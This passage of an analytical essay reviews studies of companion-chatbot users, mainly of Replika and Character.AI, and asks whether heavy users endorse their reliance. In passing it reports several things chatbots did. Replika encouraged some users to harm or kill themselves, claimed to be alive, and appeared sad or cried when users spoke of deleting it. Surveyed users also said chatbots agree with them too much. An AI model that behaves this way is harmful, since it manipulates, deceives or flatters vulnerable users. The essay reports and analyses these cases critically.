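If the figures for shame are right, they are the best evidence in any of these surveys that heavy users are troubled by their reliance, but I find them hard to believe. The ChatGPT users mostly treated it as an assistant, so I wouldn't expect them to be so ashamed of it. I also wouldn't expect people so grateful to a chatbot to have almost no respect for it. In the interviews that followed, only about a third of users reported any negative consequences, and shame was just one of these. The figures would look ordinary if the labels for shame and respect had been swapped, but that is a guess. Manoli and colleagues treat the figures as correct and call the combination of love and low respect paradoxical.

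Even if the averages were correct, shame would be ambiguous evidence of whether users endorse their attachment. One 45-year-old man told the interviewers that he would be uncomfortable telling his family and friends about his Replika, because they would think he was crazy. He was describing stigma, and people also hide relationships they are happy with from relatives who would disapprove.

Manoli and colleagues interviewed 15 Replika users and 15 ChatGPT users for 45 to 90 minutes each. All the Replika users said it had benefited their mental health, often by relieving loneliness or anxiety. One woman, whose disability had kept her at home for years, said she and her Replika had written a plan for going outside, in which she would text it if she needed help. She said she now went out more. More than half the ChatGPT users mainly described being better at their work or studies, and some had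 also learned ways to manage their emotions.

Worry about overreliance came up especially among the ChatGPT users. A 32-year-old woman who first used ChatGPT for academic work ended up consulting it about "every little thing". She clearly disapproved of her reliance. She felt lazy and no longer able to think for herself, and she had started to monitor her young son's use so that the same would not happen to him. Many other ChatGPT users avoided emotional conversations with it, some because they were anxious about "losing control".

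The Replika users tended to accept emotional reliance but to see it as second best. Nearly all said they would still prefer human relationships when circumstances allowed, though many disliked having to choose. The woman with the disability said "there's value in me having Replika" because it probably would not reject her or walk away. She approves of relying on Replika in the life she has, which is compatible with wanting a different life. A 43-year-old divorced man went further and stopped looking for human dates once he met his Replika, because it gave him everything he needed "without the hassle".

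Two other users had thought about whether this kind of relationship is good to have. One, a retired social scientist of 71, used Replika as a diary and felt better for it. He thought it could be a lifeline for isolated people, but he also thought a partner who echoes you is dangerous, because you lose the growth that comes from a mutual relationship. His view is an example of what reflection might produce, and a scale from harmful to helpful would not capture it.

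The other was a woman of about 50 who said Replika had opened her heart and made her more confident with people. She once asked it whether, if it loved her unconditionally, it should recommend that she delete the app. It replied that it wanted to take a vacation for a week or two. She was heartbroken, pleaded with it, and later erased the exchange from its memory. Her distress shows how attached she was, but not how she would have answered the question herself.

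### When the chatbot seems to need its user

Some Replika users feel that Replika needs them. Many human relationships continue partly because each person feels needed by the other, so it is harder to infer from these users' continued use that they endorse their reliance.

In *Too human and not human enough*, Laestadius, Bishop and colleagues (2022) studied posts from Replika's Reddit forum between June 2017 and April 2021. They searched for words connected with mental health, such as "depression", "lonely" and "suicidal", and discarded irrelevant results, which left 582 posts by 500 usernames. Negative or potentially harmful experiences appeared in 218 posts and positive ones in 144. Some posts contained both, so at least 220 contained neither.

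The ratio of harm to benefit is a poor guide to Replika users in general, because the search words selected people who were writing about distress, and happy users had little reason to use those words. The posts can show how people who felt harmed explained why they continued using Replika.

Several users wrote about feeling guilty. One worried about becoming addicted to Replika, and in the same post felt guilty for not talking to it enough, picturing it waiting by the phone. Another felt "extreme guilt" for having "raised" a depressed Replika by being negative around it, but could not delete it because it was their best friend. A third told their Replika they planned to delete it, and it "began to cry". The user deleted it anyway, then asked the forum how to cope with the guilt.

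Laestadius and colleagues call this pattern emotional dependence, meaning an excessive attachment that people want to continue even when it distresses them. They argue that it differs from dependence on social media because these users were attending to needs they believed Replika had. The researchers judged the attachment excessive without being able to question the users, who often described feeling obligated to stay. Someone who stays out of duty may be proud of it, as many people who care for a sick parent are, or may want to leave.

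The disabled woman whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed also felt obligated to her Replika. She asked what she owed it as a partner, given that she had a body and it did not, and so she regularly backed up their conversations. She did not seem to find this a burden. The user who pictured Replika waiting by the phone felt a similar duty and was miserable about it.

In both cases the duty depends partly on a belief about what Replika is. Some of the posts describe Replika claiming to be "real" and "alive", and users forgetting that it was not human. Other users knew it was software and felt the guilt anyway. A plain account of how Replika works could change whether the first group approves of continuing to use it, but it might not affect the second group's view.

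Abboud, Pitardi and Marriott (2026), in *Feeling Vulnerable With My AI Companion*, analysed 1,131 forum posts and then surveyed 610 people. According to the Brazilian outlet Tribuna do Paraná, the posts came from a Replika forum, but the survey respondents were US adults who had used any kind of AI companion app, so the survey numbers aren't specific to Replika.

Abboud and colleagues found that people who experienced their companion as warm and available felt less vulnerable and reported better well-being. The researchers call this "positive" dependence. People who thought the company had more control over their companion felt more vulnerable, and those who felt more vulnerable reported worse well-being. Users on the forum feared that developers would change their companion's personality or shut the service down.

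Users who saw their companion as emotionally capable tended to report better well-being. But they also tended to feel more vulnerable, particularly if the companion seemed to need them or to be sad when they were away, and feeling vulnerable was associated with worse well-being. These are associations from a survey, so it is also possible that people who already felt vulnerable were quicker to see emotions in a chatbot.

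Whether users feel comforted or vulnerable doesn't show whether they approve of their attachment to Replika. A user who fears that Luka will change her Replika values it and objects to the company's control, while one who feels uneasy because her Replika seems to need her objects to the relationship itself, which is closer to regret. Researchers can't distinguish these complaints if their questionnaire combines them under "vulnerability".

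Most forum posts also capture only one moment. Following the same people over time requires a different design, such as the one used in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (Zhang, Aledavood and colleagues, 2025), which studied changes in Reddit users' posts.

### High ratings from people who report harm

In *Are AI Companions Real Companions?*, a team led by Pradeep Kumar at the Indian Institute of Management Lucknow analysed 157,077 Google Play Store reviews of Replika. The researchers used BERT, a language model that can sort text by meaning, to find themes in the reviews, and they treated star ratings as a measure of satisfaction. The reviews included complaints about technical faults, charges and disturbing behaviour by the chatbot, and accounts of addiction, emotional dependence and withdrawal from other people.

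Business Standard reports that many users who described addictive behaviour or unhealthy attachment still rated the app highly. The researchers call this a "technology paradox" and conclude that satisfaction ratings may miss psychological risks. The newspaper doesn't give the number of these users or their share of those reporting harm.

The combination does show that a report of harm is not the same as a rejection of the app. Anyone who counts up mentions of dependence and presents the total as a count of unhappy users is making a mistake. It would be just as much of a mistake to count the stars as endorsements, because a user could give five stars to an app that she says is bad for her for several reasons:

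- She has weighed the harm against the comfort and thinks it worth it. She resembles Frankfurt's willing addict, and of all these users she is the only one whose rating expresses endorsement.
- She is rating the software. Replika does what it promises and does it well, and she wishes she didn't want it so much. A drinker can say the same of an excellent whisky.
- She rated it in her first happy week, or on a good evening, and would give a different answer now.
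- She meant no harm by what the researchers counted as harm. "I'm addicted to this app" is often a compliment, and a model that sorts 157,077 reviews may sometimes miss this.

Low ratings are also hard to interpret. A user who gives one star because Luka put her favourite feature behind a paywall is annoyed at losing something she wants, and she may endorse her reliance more firmly than a user who gives five.

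The people who review Replika are also probably not typical of its users. Users who feel neither delighted nor cheated have little reason to write a review, and those who are ashamed of using the app have a good reason not to.

### The Replika that these users knew

Luka has changed Replika several times, so users who answered years apart were judging different products. Laestadius and colleagues collected posts from 2017 to April 2021, including angry reactions from late 2020, when Luka moved many free features into a paid subscription. In some of the worst cases, users shared screenshots in which Replika agreed that the users should hurt or kill themselves.

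When Maples and colleagues surveyed the students in late 2021, Replika combined a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 language model with scripted conversations, some written by clinical psychologists. It referred users to a crisis line if they mentioned suicide or abuse in certain words. According to Maples and colleagues, Luka had not then programmed it to start therapeutic or intimate conversations. Their paper also mentions GPT-4, but OpenAI didn't release it until March 2023, so the students had not been using it.

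Guingrich and Graziano's users answered in early 2023, when Replika still ran on an adapted GPT-3. Luka removed erotic role-play at around the same time, which many users experienced as a breakup, and some of the ratings may reflect that shock. Replika has also grown from more than 10 million users in 2022 to more than 30 million by August 2024, and the newer users may want different things than the early enthusiasts did.

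Some of the older findings probably apply better to current chatbots than others. Newer language models follow a conversation much better than GPT-3 did, so complaints about nonsensical replies should be less common. But a chatbot that talks more convincingly may also be more convincing when it appears lonely, and Abboud and colleagues' results suggest that users still worry about this.

The alternatives to Replika have also changed. The students who praised it in 2021 for always being there were comparing it with friends who were asleep, counsellors they could not afford and chatbots much cruder than today's. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022. A student who relies on Replika today has chosen it over several other chatbots that are also available at any hour, and might give different reasons for preferring it.

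## How do Character.AI users judge their use?

On Character.AI, people can create characters or talk to ones that other users have made, including romantic partners, fictional heroes, mentors and therapists. A Replika user usually has one companion, while someone on Character.AI may talk to a dozen characters in a week. This makes it harder to know what users are judging, because the same conversation could be company for one person and fiction for another.

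The most detailed evidence comes from *The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), for which researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon surveyed 1,131 Character.AI users and analysed chatbot conversations that some of them shared. The researchers asked how the chatbots had affected users' lives for better and for worse, and some users condemned their own use in reply. The researchers did not ask whether users approved of relying on the chatbots.

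### How the study worked

The researchers recruited participants through Prolific and accepted native English speakers in the United States who had used Character.AI for more than a month and talked to at least three characters. Of the 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 qualified and 1,131 finished the ten-minute survey, for which they received $4. All were adults, and half had used Character.AI for over a year.

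Participants could earn another $20 by donating their chat logs. A browser extension exported the logs, and people could remove sensitive passages before uploading them. In the preprint, 244 people donated 4,363 sessions, about 18 each, containing 413,509 messages. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2026), reports 237 donors, so the team seems to have revised the data. The results below are from the preprint unless stated otherwise.

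The study had no threshold for heavy use. The average answer to the question about daily time fell between "10–30 minutes" and "31–60 minutes". Joan's three hours would put her at or near the top of that scale, whose highest option was more than three hours.

Zhang and colleagues wanted to know who was using Character.AI for companionship, by which they meant emotional or interpersonal engagement. They measured it in three ways:

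| Measure | How the researchers got it | What counted as companionship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated motive | Users picked one main purpose from a list | Choosing the social or relational option | 11.8% of users |
| Description of the relationship | Users described it in a few keywords, which GPT-4o then sorted | Words such as "friend", "companion" or "romantic partner" | 51.1% of users |
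| Content of chats | One language model summarised each donated session and another classified the summary | A session classified as relational | At least one such session for 92.9% of donors, though this figure is doubtful |

### Why the three measures disagree

Character.AI users say they are there for fun, but their chats suggest companionship. Zhang and colleagues treat companionship as something that can develop without being a user's main aim, so the users need not be lying. That is plausible, and some of the gap also comes from how the researchers asked.

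The question about motive allowed only one answer, so someone who mostly writes adventure stories with her characters and sometimes confides in one would correctly choose entertainment. The definition of the social option also used academic language, such as "a personal, human-like means of interaction with social value", and people who just want someone to talk to might not realise it applied to them.

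The question about the relationship had the opposite problem. It gave four example answers (friend, system, partner and tool), and users in a hurry could have copied "friend", which counts as companionship, or "partner", which the researchers classed as romantic. Even so, 46.8 percent of the people who had chosen a main purpose other than companionship described the relationship in companionship terms, and the examples are unlikely to account for all of them.

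The result from the chats is the least secure because the reported percentages conflict. Zhang and colleagues report that 92.9 percent of donors had at least one companionship session, but also that only 47.8 percent of users who did not choose companionship as their main purpose had one. Only 12.7 percent of donors chose companionship, so even if all of them had such a session, the total for all donors would be about 54 percent. The 92.9 percent may refer only to donors who named companionship as their main purpose, which would make the numbers fit, but the preprint applies it to everyone who shared transcripts.

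The preprint's figures for conversation topics have a similar problem. They are almost certainly shares of donors who had touched on a topic at least once, although the preprint describes them as shares of donated sessions. It gives 80.3 percent for emotional and social support, 77.9 percent for storytelling and 68.0 percent for romantic role-play, which correspond exactly to 196, 190 and 166 people out of 244. The other three percentages in the list also match whole numbers of people. Shares of donors can be much higher than shares of sessions, because a donor counts after touching on a topic once.

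Role-play also makes the sessions hard to interpret. In one session that the researchers give as an example of emotional support, a user asks a "wise and experienced being" for the strength to carry on a legacy in an ongoing conflict. This could be a lonely person asking for help, but it reads more like someone playing a young king. Human annotators agreed with the model's classifications 93 percent of the time, so the model was classifying sessions as the researchers intended. But the annotators hadn't written the messages, so they couldn't know whether the fears belonged to the user or to a character.

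A man might choose "entertainment" and approve of his use as he would of a video game, while his logs show that he tells a character about a divorce most nights. If the divorce is his own and he hasn't noticed how often he brings it up, his approval isn't yet reflective endorsement, because it doesn't take a relevant fact into account. After reading the logs, he might withdraw his approval, or he might be pleased to find that the game was also doing him good. If the divorce belongs to a character he plays, his first answer was right. The logs are a reason to ask him about his use, but only he can say whether he endorses it.

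### Who donated their chats

According to the supplement, participants were more likely to donate if they were single, had used Character.AI for longer, or were more willing to tell a chatbot personal things. The odds that a single person would donate were about one and a half times those of someone in a relationship. People with higher well-being were less likely to donate.

Users who donated chats were, on average, less involved with Character.AI than the rest of the sample, according to the supplement's table and the preprint's averages, although the supplement's text describes them as more intensive users. The donated chats are therefore weaker evidence about heavy users. Donors could also choose which conversations to share, and may have left out the ones they were most ashamed of.

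The researchers used a Heckman model to correct for selection bias. The model estimates how likely each person was to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. They based this estimate on time on the app, gender, age and relationship status. They left out intensity, willingness to disclose and well-being, although all three predicted who donated, so the correction probably misses some of the bias.

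### Proud of it, or sorry to lose it?

Two statements in the survey roughly capture the difference between attachment and endorsement. Participants rated them from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree"). "I would be sorry if character chatbots were no longer available" averaged 5.01, while "I am proud to tell people I use character chatbots" averaged 4.10, just above the midpoint. Participants were more divided on the second statement than on any of the other four about attachment and routine.

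So the typical user would miss the chatbots but was not especially proud of using them. This is far from showing that users disapproved, since people may keep quiet about a habit they are happy with. They can also approve of a habit without being proud of it, as most people do with television.

Zhang and colleagues combined the two statements into an "intensity" score with three others, about daily routine and feeling out of touch, and with users' answers about daily time and the number of chatbots they could talk to about private matters. They did not analyse pride separately. A high score can therefore mean long hours, strong attachment, pride or some mixture, which affects how to read their findings on well-being.

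### Well-being and companionship

The well-being score is the average of six ratings from 1 to 7: life satisfaction, good feelings, bad feelings, loneliness, support from others and a sense of belonging. People whose main motive was companionship scored 0.47 points lower than people with other motives, after adjustment for intensity, time on the app, gender, age and relationship status. In the same model, single people also scored 0.47 points lower than people in relationships, so the difference is moderate. People who described the relationship in companionship terms scored 0.32 points lower than others. Donors with a larger share of companionship sessions also tended to have lower well-being (a coefficient of -0.27).

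By contrast, each one-unit rise in intensity was associated with well-being 0.26 or 0.29 points higher in the full sample, depending on which survey measure of companionship was in the model. Happier people may use Character.AI more, or people who are proud of what they do may be happier. Some participants may also tend to agree with survey statements whatever their content, which would raise their scores on both scales. Among donors, the association was not statistically significant (-0.08).

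In Zhang and colleagues' estimates, more intense users with a companionship motive were about as well off as less intense ones. Among people with other motives, well-being rose by 0.29 points per unit of intensity. The estimated slope for people with a companionship motive was 0.30 lower, which gives 0.29 − 0.30 = −0.01. The gap between the groups widened with intensity because well-being rose among people with other motives. These coefficients don't quite support the paper's heading for the finding, "The more intense the companionship use, the lower the well-being". The other two measures of companionship showed no significant interaction with intensity.

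The result for self-disclosure is more worrying. Among people with other motives, willingness to tell a chatbot personal things had little relation to well-being (a slope of 0.07). Among those with a companionship motive, people who were more willing tended to have lower well-being (0.07 − 0.38 = −0.31). However, the questions were about finding it easier, or less embarrassing, to share things with a character. People who find it painful to confide in others would agree, and they may have had lower well-being long before they tried Character.AI. This result also appeared only with the stated motive.

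People with fewer close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to name companionship as their motive (-0.03) and more willing to disclose (-0.11), but they did not use the chatbots more intensely. Well-being was about half a point higher for each standard deviation increase in network size. The interactions between companionship and network size were not significant (0.07, 0.01 and -0.02), so the regressions don't show what the preprint's abstract suggests, that companionship use was associated with especially low well-being among people who lacked strong human support. The positive association between intensity of use and well-being was weaker among people with larger networks (-0.11).

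All of this comes from a single survey at one point in time. Stanford (2026) quoted Diyi Yang, whose lab ran the study, as saying that in many cases people "actually feel more lonely engaging with AI". The data can't establish that chatbots make people lonelier, because lonely people may seek out chatbots, as the preprint acknowledges. We also can't infer from users' low well-being what they think of their reliance. They could be glad to have the chatbot, just as most people who take painkillers are glad to have them despite being in more pain than people who don't.

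### What users said was good and bad

The survey's two open questions came closer to asking users to judge their use. In one, participants described how interacting with character chatbots had positively affected their lives, and in the other, how it had negatively affected them. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort the answers into themes. The supplement gives three examples of each theme but no counts, so it doesn't show how many users felt that way.

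The benefits people mentioned included comfort, fun, conversation practice and help with writing. One said the characters helped with panic attacks "better than humans do". Another was too embarrassed to role-play with real people and had found "a sense of friendship" with the chatbots. These perceived benefits resemble those Replika users reported.

Some of the negative answers express plain disapproval, which a user could feel even while enjoying the app every night. One user called the chatbots "an unhealthy coping mechanism for loneliness" and described getting so attached that they talked to the chatbots for hours. This user admitted that the chatbots met the need immediately, but still judged them a bad way to meet it. Another said that growing dependence on chatbots for emotional support was getting in the way of asking friends, family or professionals for help. A third felt unable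 to "grow emotionally" while clinging to virtual interactions.

Some other answers under the negative themes don't express disapproval. The theme "Unhealthy Attachment" includes a user whose partner became jealous of their flirting with characters. The couple argued, but the user wrote, "ultimately, I didn't care and continued to use the chatbots". Another user in the same theme was afraid of becoming attached to something that isn't real, but believed the experience would help with future relationships. Adding up the negative themes to estimate how many users regret their reliance would count both of these people.

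A few users judged how they had used Character.AI in the past. One had spent all their free time talking to characters "at one point", avoided responsibilities, and refreshed the page obsessively during outages. Another had found the chatbots addictive and had since cut down. Both disapproved of their earlier use, but their answers don't show what they thought of their present use, which they may have reduced to a level they were happy with. The survey recruited active users, so it missed anyone who had left for good, including members of forums for quitting Character.AI.

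Some of the answers may also not describe the writer's own experience. One printed under "Task Assistance" begins "Enhance Productivity: Some users employ chatbots as virtual assistants", which looks like text pasted from a chatbot. Several others are equally impersonal. Of the people who did not donate chats, 47.7 percent said they used character chatbots mainly for productivity, compared with 13.5 percent of donors, who had to provide real logs from Character.AI. Some participants may have been thinking of ChatGPT or not have used Character.AI much. The personal and slightly awkward answers, like the one about the jealous partner, are easier to believe.

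### What teenagers write

The survey included only adults. The evidence on teenagers comes from their online posts. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) started with 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities. They searched for words about attachment, distress, overuse and recovery, then used a language model to pick out posts probably written by 13-to-17-year-olds, based on clues such as mentions of exams, teachers and parents. They extracted quotations from the remaining posts, ending up with 3,930 posts by 3,523 accounts. They label the posts they cite by platform: Character.AI, Replika, ChatGPT or Janitor AI, another role-play service.

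Nobody verified the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, about 95 percent of the model's teenage labels were correct, but it missed about a quarter of the posts it should have labelled teenage. The researchers paraphrased the quotations below to protect the writers.

The strongest self-judgment in the study is from a Character.AI user, who felt they had "turned against the person I want to be". This is close to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, since the user wants to use the chatbot but also wants not to be moved by that desire. Another teenager knowingly kept choosing the chatbot over revising for exams days or weeks away. A third did well in hard classes but took no pleasure in it, because they were thinking about the chatbot while the teacher spoke.

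Namvarpour and colleagues group such posts with others about stigma, including one from a user who expected people to treat chatbot users as "morally lesser". But a teenager who fears what classmates would think may see nothing wrong with using Character.AI. One who feels they have betrayed their own ideals would still object even if every classmate used it too. The two feelings can be hard to separate at 15, when people often learn from each other what to be ashamed of.

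The largest of the study's seven groups covers moral, social and academic harms, with 1,730 of the 3,930 posts (44 percent). This share is not an estimate of how many teenagers disapprove of their reliance, because the search terms favoured posts about overuse and recovery, and the researchers told the model that extracted quotations to prioritise dependence and difficulty stopping. The next largest group, with 1,553 posts, is about chatbots as an always-available source of support. A post could belong to both groups.

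Some teenagers described benefits they seemed to stand by. One Character.AI user tried out pronouns with a chatbot because it felt less awkward than with a person, and learned something about their gender. Another practised romantic conversations with a chatbot, which gave them the confidence to tell their crush they liked him. Others accepted that minors need protection from sexual content but objected to age limits that also removed comfort and creative play.

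Users sometimes felt guilty about leaving the chatbot rather than about using it. One teenager felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because doing so seemed to hurt the chatbot, although they knew it wasn't real.

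## Do people who call themselves dependent object to it?

People who call themselves dependent on an app may not mind being dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026), in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, asked young chatbot users whether they were dependent on chatbots and whether they relied on them too much. Those who said they were dependent typically said they did not rely on chatbots too much. But some who called themselves dependent also wrote that they felt they were losing skills and confidence.

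### Who called themselves dependent

Between June and August 2025, Milton and colleagues surveyed 290 people in the United States aged 18 to 25, recruited through Prolific and an internal newsletter for interns. Participants had to use a chatbot at least once a week, so the sample could include light users.

Participants described in their own words what it means to depend on AI, then rated how much they agreed that they were dependent. Seventy-four, about a quarter, chose "somewhat agree" or "strongly agree". The researchers compared them with the other 216, some of whom neither agreed nor disagreed.

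Participants could mean different things by "dependent". The researchers had also told them that dependence could have good sides, as when people depend on glasses to see. This was a sensible way to stop participants from assuming the worst, but it may have made some of them readier to call themselves dependent. People who depend on a chatbot in the way they depend on glasses have little reason to object.

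The typical self-described dependent used chatbots several times a day and said their use had increased a lot, while the typical person in the other group used them several times a week. The two groups did not differ in how long they spent in one sitting, so long sessions like Joan's three-hour evenings did not set the dependents apart.

Only five of the 74 used chatbots for companionship, such as talking to favourite characters, so most of what follows is about people who depend on a general assistant for coursework, code and everyday decisions. People who depend on Replika for love might answer differently.

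### "I rely too much on AI chatbots"

Milton and colleagues also asked participants how strongly they agreed with statements from existing questionnaires, including the two that OpenAI and MIT used to score emotional dependence and problematic use. They reported each group's median answer, with higher numbers meaning stronger agreement.

| Statement | Range | Median, self-described dependents | Median, others |
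|---|---|---|---|
| "I am interested in using AI chatbots in my daily life" | 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| "Much of society will benefit from a future full of AI chatbots" | 1 to 5 | 4 | 3 |
| "I become fully absorbed when using AI chatbot" | 1 to 4 | 3 | 1 |
| "I rely too much on AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 2 | 1 |
| "I find it difficult to control my use of AI chatbots" | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 |
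| Having tried to spend less time on chatbots and failed | 1 to 4 | 1 | 1 |

The fourth statement comes closest to asking whether users endorse their reliance. The median answer among the dependents was 2, so at least half disagreed with it. Nearly half could still have agreed, because the researchers don't give the full spread of answers. Across all 290 participants, those who more firmly called themselves dependent were also more inclined to say they relied too much (a correlation of 0.44). People who call themselves dependent are therefore more likely than others to object to their level of reliance. The typical one doesn't object, but this doesn't mean they approve of it.

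The dependents were also more likely to find chatbots exciting, to see many beneficial uses for them and to want to use them in their own jobs. Most of these statements were about AI in general, and people can agree with them while regretting their own reliance. But the typical dependent agreed with the statement about daily life, which is more personal. We wouldn't expect that from someone like Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who wants to be rid of his habit. We can't infer that dependence made people more positive about AI, because people who like AI probably use it more and come to depend on it for that reason.

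At least half of the dependent users gave the lowest possible answer to each of the two statements about losing control. Answers to the statement about trying to cut down are hard to interpret, because people would disagree with it if they had never wanted to cut down, if they had wanted to but not tried, or if they had tried and succeeded. Only the first group might be content with how much they use chatbots.

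Milton and colleagues conclude that existing questionnaires don't capture what young people mean by dependence, because people who called themselves dependent mostly scored low on them. They want researchers to base new measures on users' own accounts. Their argument is strongest for items borrowed from relationship research, such as one about feeling an unbearable emptiness when a chatbot becomes distant. Someone who depends on ChatGPT to debug Python has little reason to agree with that item.

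But the questionnaires may be accurate. They measure distress and loss of control, and these 74 people may have had little of either. Some may have called themselves dependent even though they thought their habit was mild. The typical respondent in this group did agree with the item on absorption, but people also become absorbed in things they are glad to be doing.

### Better grades and weaker skills

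The written answers are less positive than the ratings. One student credited chatbots with better grades but also wrote that handing over schoolwork "has decreased the amount of learning I've done". The answer doesn't show whether the student thought the better grades were worth learning less.

A programmer who used AI to write large parts of their code noticed their own coding skills "begin to atrophy" as they spent more time reviewing code than writing it. They also described "a pressure in the world to move faster", which made it seem unrewarding to spend hours on a problem without help. The programmer might approve of relying on AI as long as employers expect that speed, and still wish that employers didn't expect it. The disabled woman whom Manoli and colleagues interviewed took a similar view of Replika, which she valued given the life she had.

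Other participants objected more plainly. One turned to chatbots too quickly despite knowing it would probably be better to do the work themselves. Another thought their career could suffer unless they stopped relying on chatbots and started thinking for themselves.

A few described a loss of confidence. One wrote, "I almost feel helpless sometimes without an AI chatbot", though they knew they could learn new things without one. Another wondered whether they had fewer skills than they had thought. Someone who underestimates herself may endorse her reliance for a bad reason. If she worked without a chatbot for a month and found she could manage, she might withdraw that endorsement or decide she preferred the help anyway.

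Two accounts concerned emotional or social life. One participant vented to a chatbot about personal struggles and called this "an unhealthy habit". Another said a chatbot's feedback had made them more social and better at communicating. Only five dependent participants used chatbots for companionship, too few to show which experience is more common among people who rely on them for that.

Milton and colleagues don't say how many people described lost skills, or how the people they quote rated the statement about relying too much. The ratings and accounts come from the same group, but the people who regretted losing skills may have been the ones who agreed that they relied too much. A few people, such as the student with better grades, described both a benefit and a regret. Milton and colleagues also didn't test anyone's skills, so we can't tell from their study whether those skills had declined.

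Some of the harshest comments came from participants describing other people they considered dependent. One thought these people were "making no effort to learn, grow, or think independently". Many of the remarks about declining critical thinking were also about other people. These participants may be right about their friends, but their comments shouldn't be counted as objections from people who call themselves dependent.

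Milton and colleagues interpret the accounts through self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships with others. They define autonomy as feeling in control of one's behaviour and endorsing it, and conclude that constantly handing tasks to chatbots reduces it. But they largely infer this loss of autonomy from the fact that people handed over decisions, rather than from participants saying they did not endorse their behaviour. People can delegate a task and still endorse doing so, as most people who have an accountant do their taxes do.

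### Is it addiction?

Some researchers describe certain kinds of heavy chatbot use as a behavioural addiction, meaning an addiction to an activity rather than a substance. The label matters when users endorse their own reliance, because we tend to discount what addicts say about their habits. When a man with a gambling addiction says he is happy with how much he bets, his family may take this as a symptom.

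Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux questioned the idea of "ChatGPT addiction" in a 2025 article in *Addictive Behaviors*. Milton and colleagues cite it to support the worry that applying criteria for substance addiction to chatbots may classify some ordinary uses as a disorder.

In a 2026 review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports*, a team led by Onour Impram and Attila Szabo examined 12 studies of people's involvement with robots and chatbots (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI chatbots*). They found that the studies did not establish either a distinct behavioural addiction or true attachment in the psychological sense, which requires more than affection or frequent use. They also found that involvement varied widely, with no single path from warm feelings to a disorder.

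Dolan notes that relying on a chatbot for reassurance or to feel better isn't a disorder in itself. Joan's three hours an evening would not count as problematic use on their own, but they might if she kept missing work because of them.

The review gives reason for caution about the label, but it doesn't show that nobody is addicted. It covers only 12 studies, published or posted between 2010 and 2025, some of them about physical robots. The researchers had also lost the detailed records of their original search, so they had to recheck each study and do not claim their set is complete.

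However, PsyPost's *Researchers identify three distinct faces of AI chatbot addiction* describes a study in which users' accounts matched established criteria for behavioural addiction. Many users thought mostly about chatbots, at the expense of other activities. Others had tried and failed to quit, became distressed without access, or could not manage their feelings. The most common of the three types the study identified was escapist role-play, in which people became immersed in a fictional world and sometimes preferred it to their own lives.

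These findings can both be true, because people can try and fail to quit even if psychologists never agree that chatbot addiction is a distinct disorder. The findings also come from different users. Most of Milton and colleagues' participants used chatbots for practical tasks, and someone who asks for help with a maths assignment may have little in common with someone who spends the night role-playing in a fictional kingdom.

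Some symptoms are also better evidence than others of whether people endorse their reliance. Failed attempts to quit are the strongest evidence, because they show that a person wanted to stop. Thinking about a chatbot most of the time is less clear evidence, since people can welcome being just as preoccupied with a new boyfriend or a half-written novel.

Suppose someone talks to a chatbot every day and would miss it, but can stop when she likes, isn't distressed by her use and neglects nothing important. Her continued use is better evidence of endorsement than an addict's, because she could stop if she disapproved. It isn't proof, since she may never have formed a view. If researchers called her addicted because of her hours or absorption alone, other people would have an excuse to dismiss her approval as a symptom. Heavy users could then hardly ever count as endorsing their reliance, whatever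 they said.

Loss of control doesn't rule out endorsement either. Frankfurt's willing addict can't stop and is glad to continue. Researchers would have to ask about control and approval separately to find out whether a user resembles him.

Most of the 74 self-described dependents seem to have been strongly involved without losing control. An addiction questionnaire can miss complaints like the programmer's in this group. Such people may be able to close the chatbot and feel no distress when it is unavailable, but still dislike what relying on it is doing to their abilities.

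### What larger surveys asked

Larger surveys reach people who would never join a fan forum, but they offer little direct evidence about whether users endorse their reliance. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third had used AI as a companion. The closest measure of endorsement that Gault reports is how young people rated the quality of their AI companionship. Almost half of Australians with an AI companion rated it as high quality, compared with 12 percent in Poland, and in most countries the most common rating was medium.

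Like Replika's star ratings, these scores don't show whether users approve of their reliance. Gallup also warned against comparing the scores too closely with those for human friendships, because young people may expect different things from a chatbot than from a friend.

Elon University (2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults it called "AI companion users" in May 2026 for *The Rise of AI Companions*, a report that shares its title with Zhang and colleagues' Character.AI preprint. The university defined the term broadly. People qualified if they had used a chatbot in the past six months for any of seven purposes, one of which was to amuse or entertain themselves. Only 36 percent used chatbots every day, and 45 percent described AI as just a tool, like a search engine or calculator.

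None of the 80 questions in Elon University's survey asked whether people used AI too much, approved of relying on it or wanted to rely on it less. One question came somewhat closer. It asked, "Does AI ever seem to..." and listed possible answers, and 15 percent chose "Make you feel less in touch with reality". Most people would probably object to that effect, but someone who uses role-play to escape a bad day might want it.

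In written answers about their relationship with AI, some people described their reliance without judging it. One, who lived a very isolated life because of health conditions, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." This person explained why they relied on AI but didn't say whether they were glad to. Few of the dependent young people in Milton and colleagues' study said they relied on AI for company.

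The most suggestive result is in Elon University's report, where 20 percent had used AI to assess whether they were using AI "in a healthy or dependent way". Some may have asked out of curiosity, but others had presumably begun to form a view of their reliance. The report doesn't include what they concluded. Its wording also contrasts "healthy" with "dependent", which doesn't obviously allow for people who think their dependence is healthy.

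These people had asked a chatbot the question, and its answer may not be reliable. In the same survey, 35 percent said that AI seemed to "Agree with you too much". If a user wants to hear that her reliance is healthy, a chatbot may tell her so, and she may then approve of her reliance more firmly without learning anything new about it.

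## What do users say after quitting, cutting down or losing access?

Current users can only guess what their life would be like without a chatbot. People who have given one up or lost it know, which makes their views on their earlier reliance useful. Most of the evidence comes from Reddit, where people wrote about whatever was on their minds, often on a bad day, rather than answering researchers' questions. Researchers later sorted the posts by theme.

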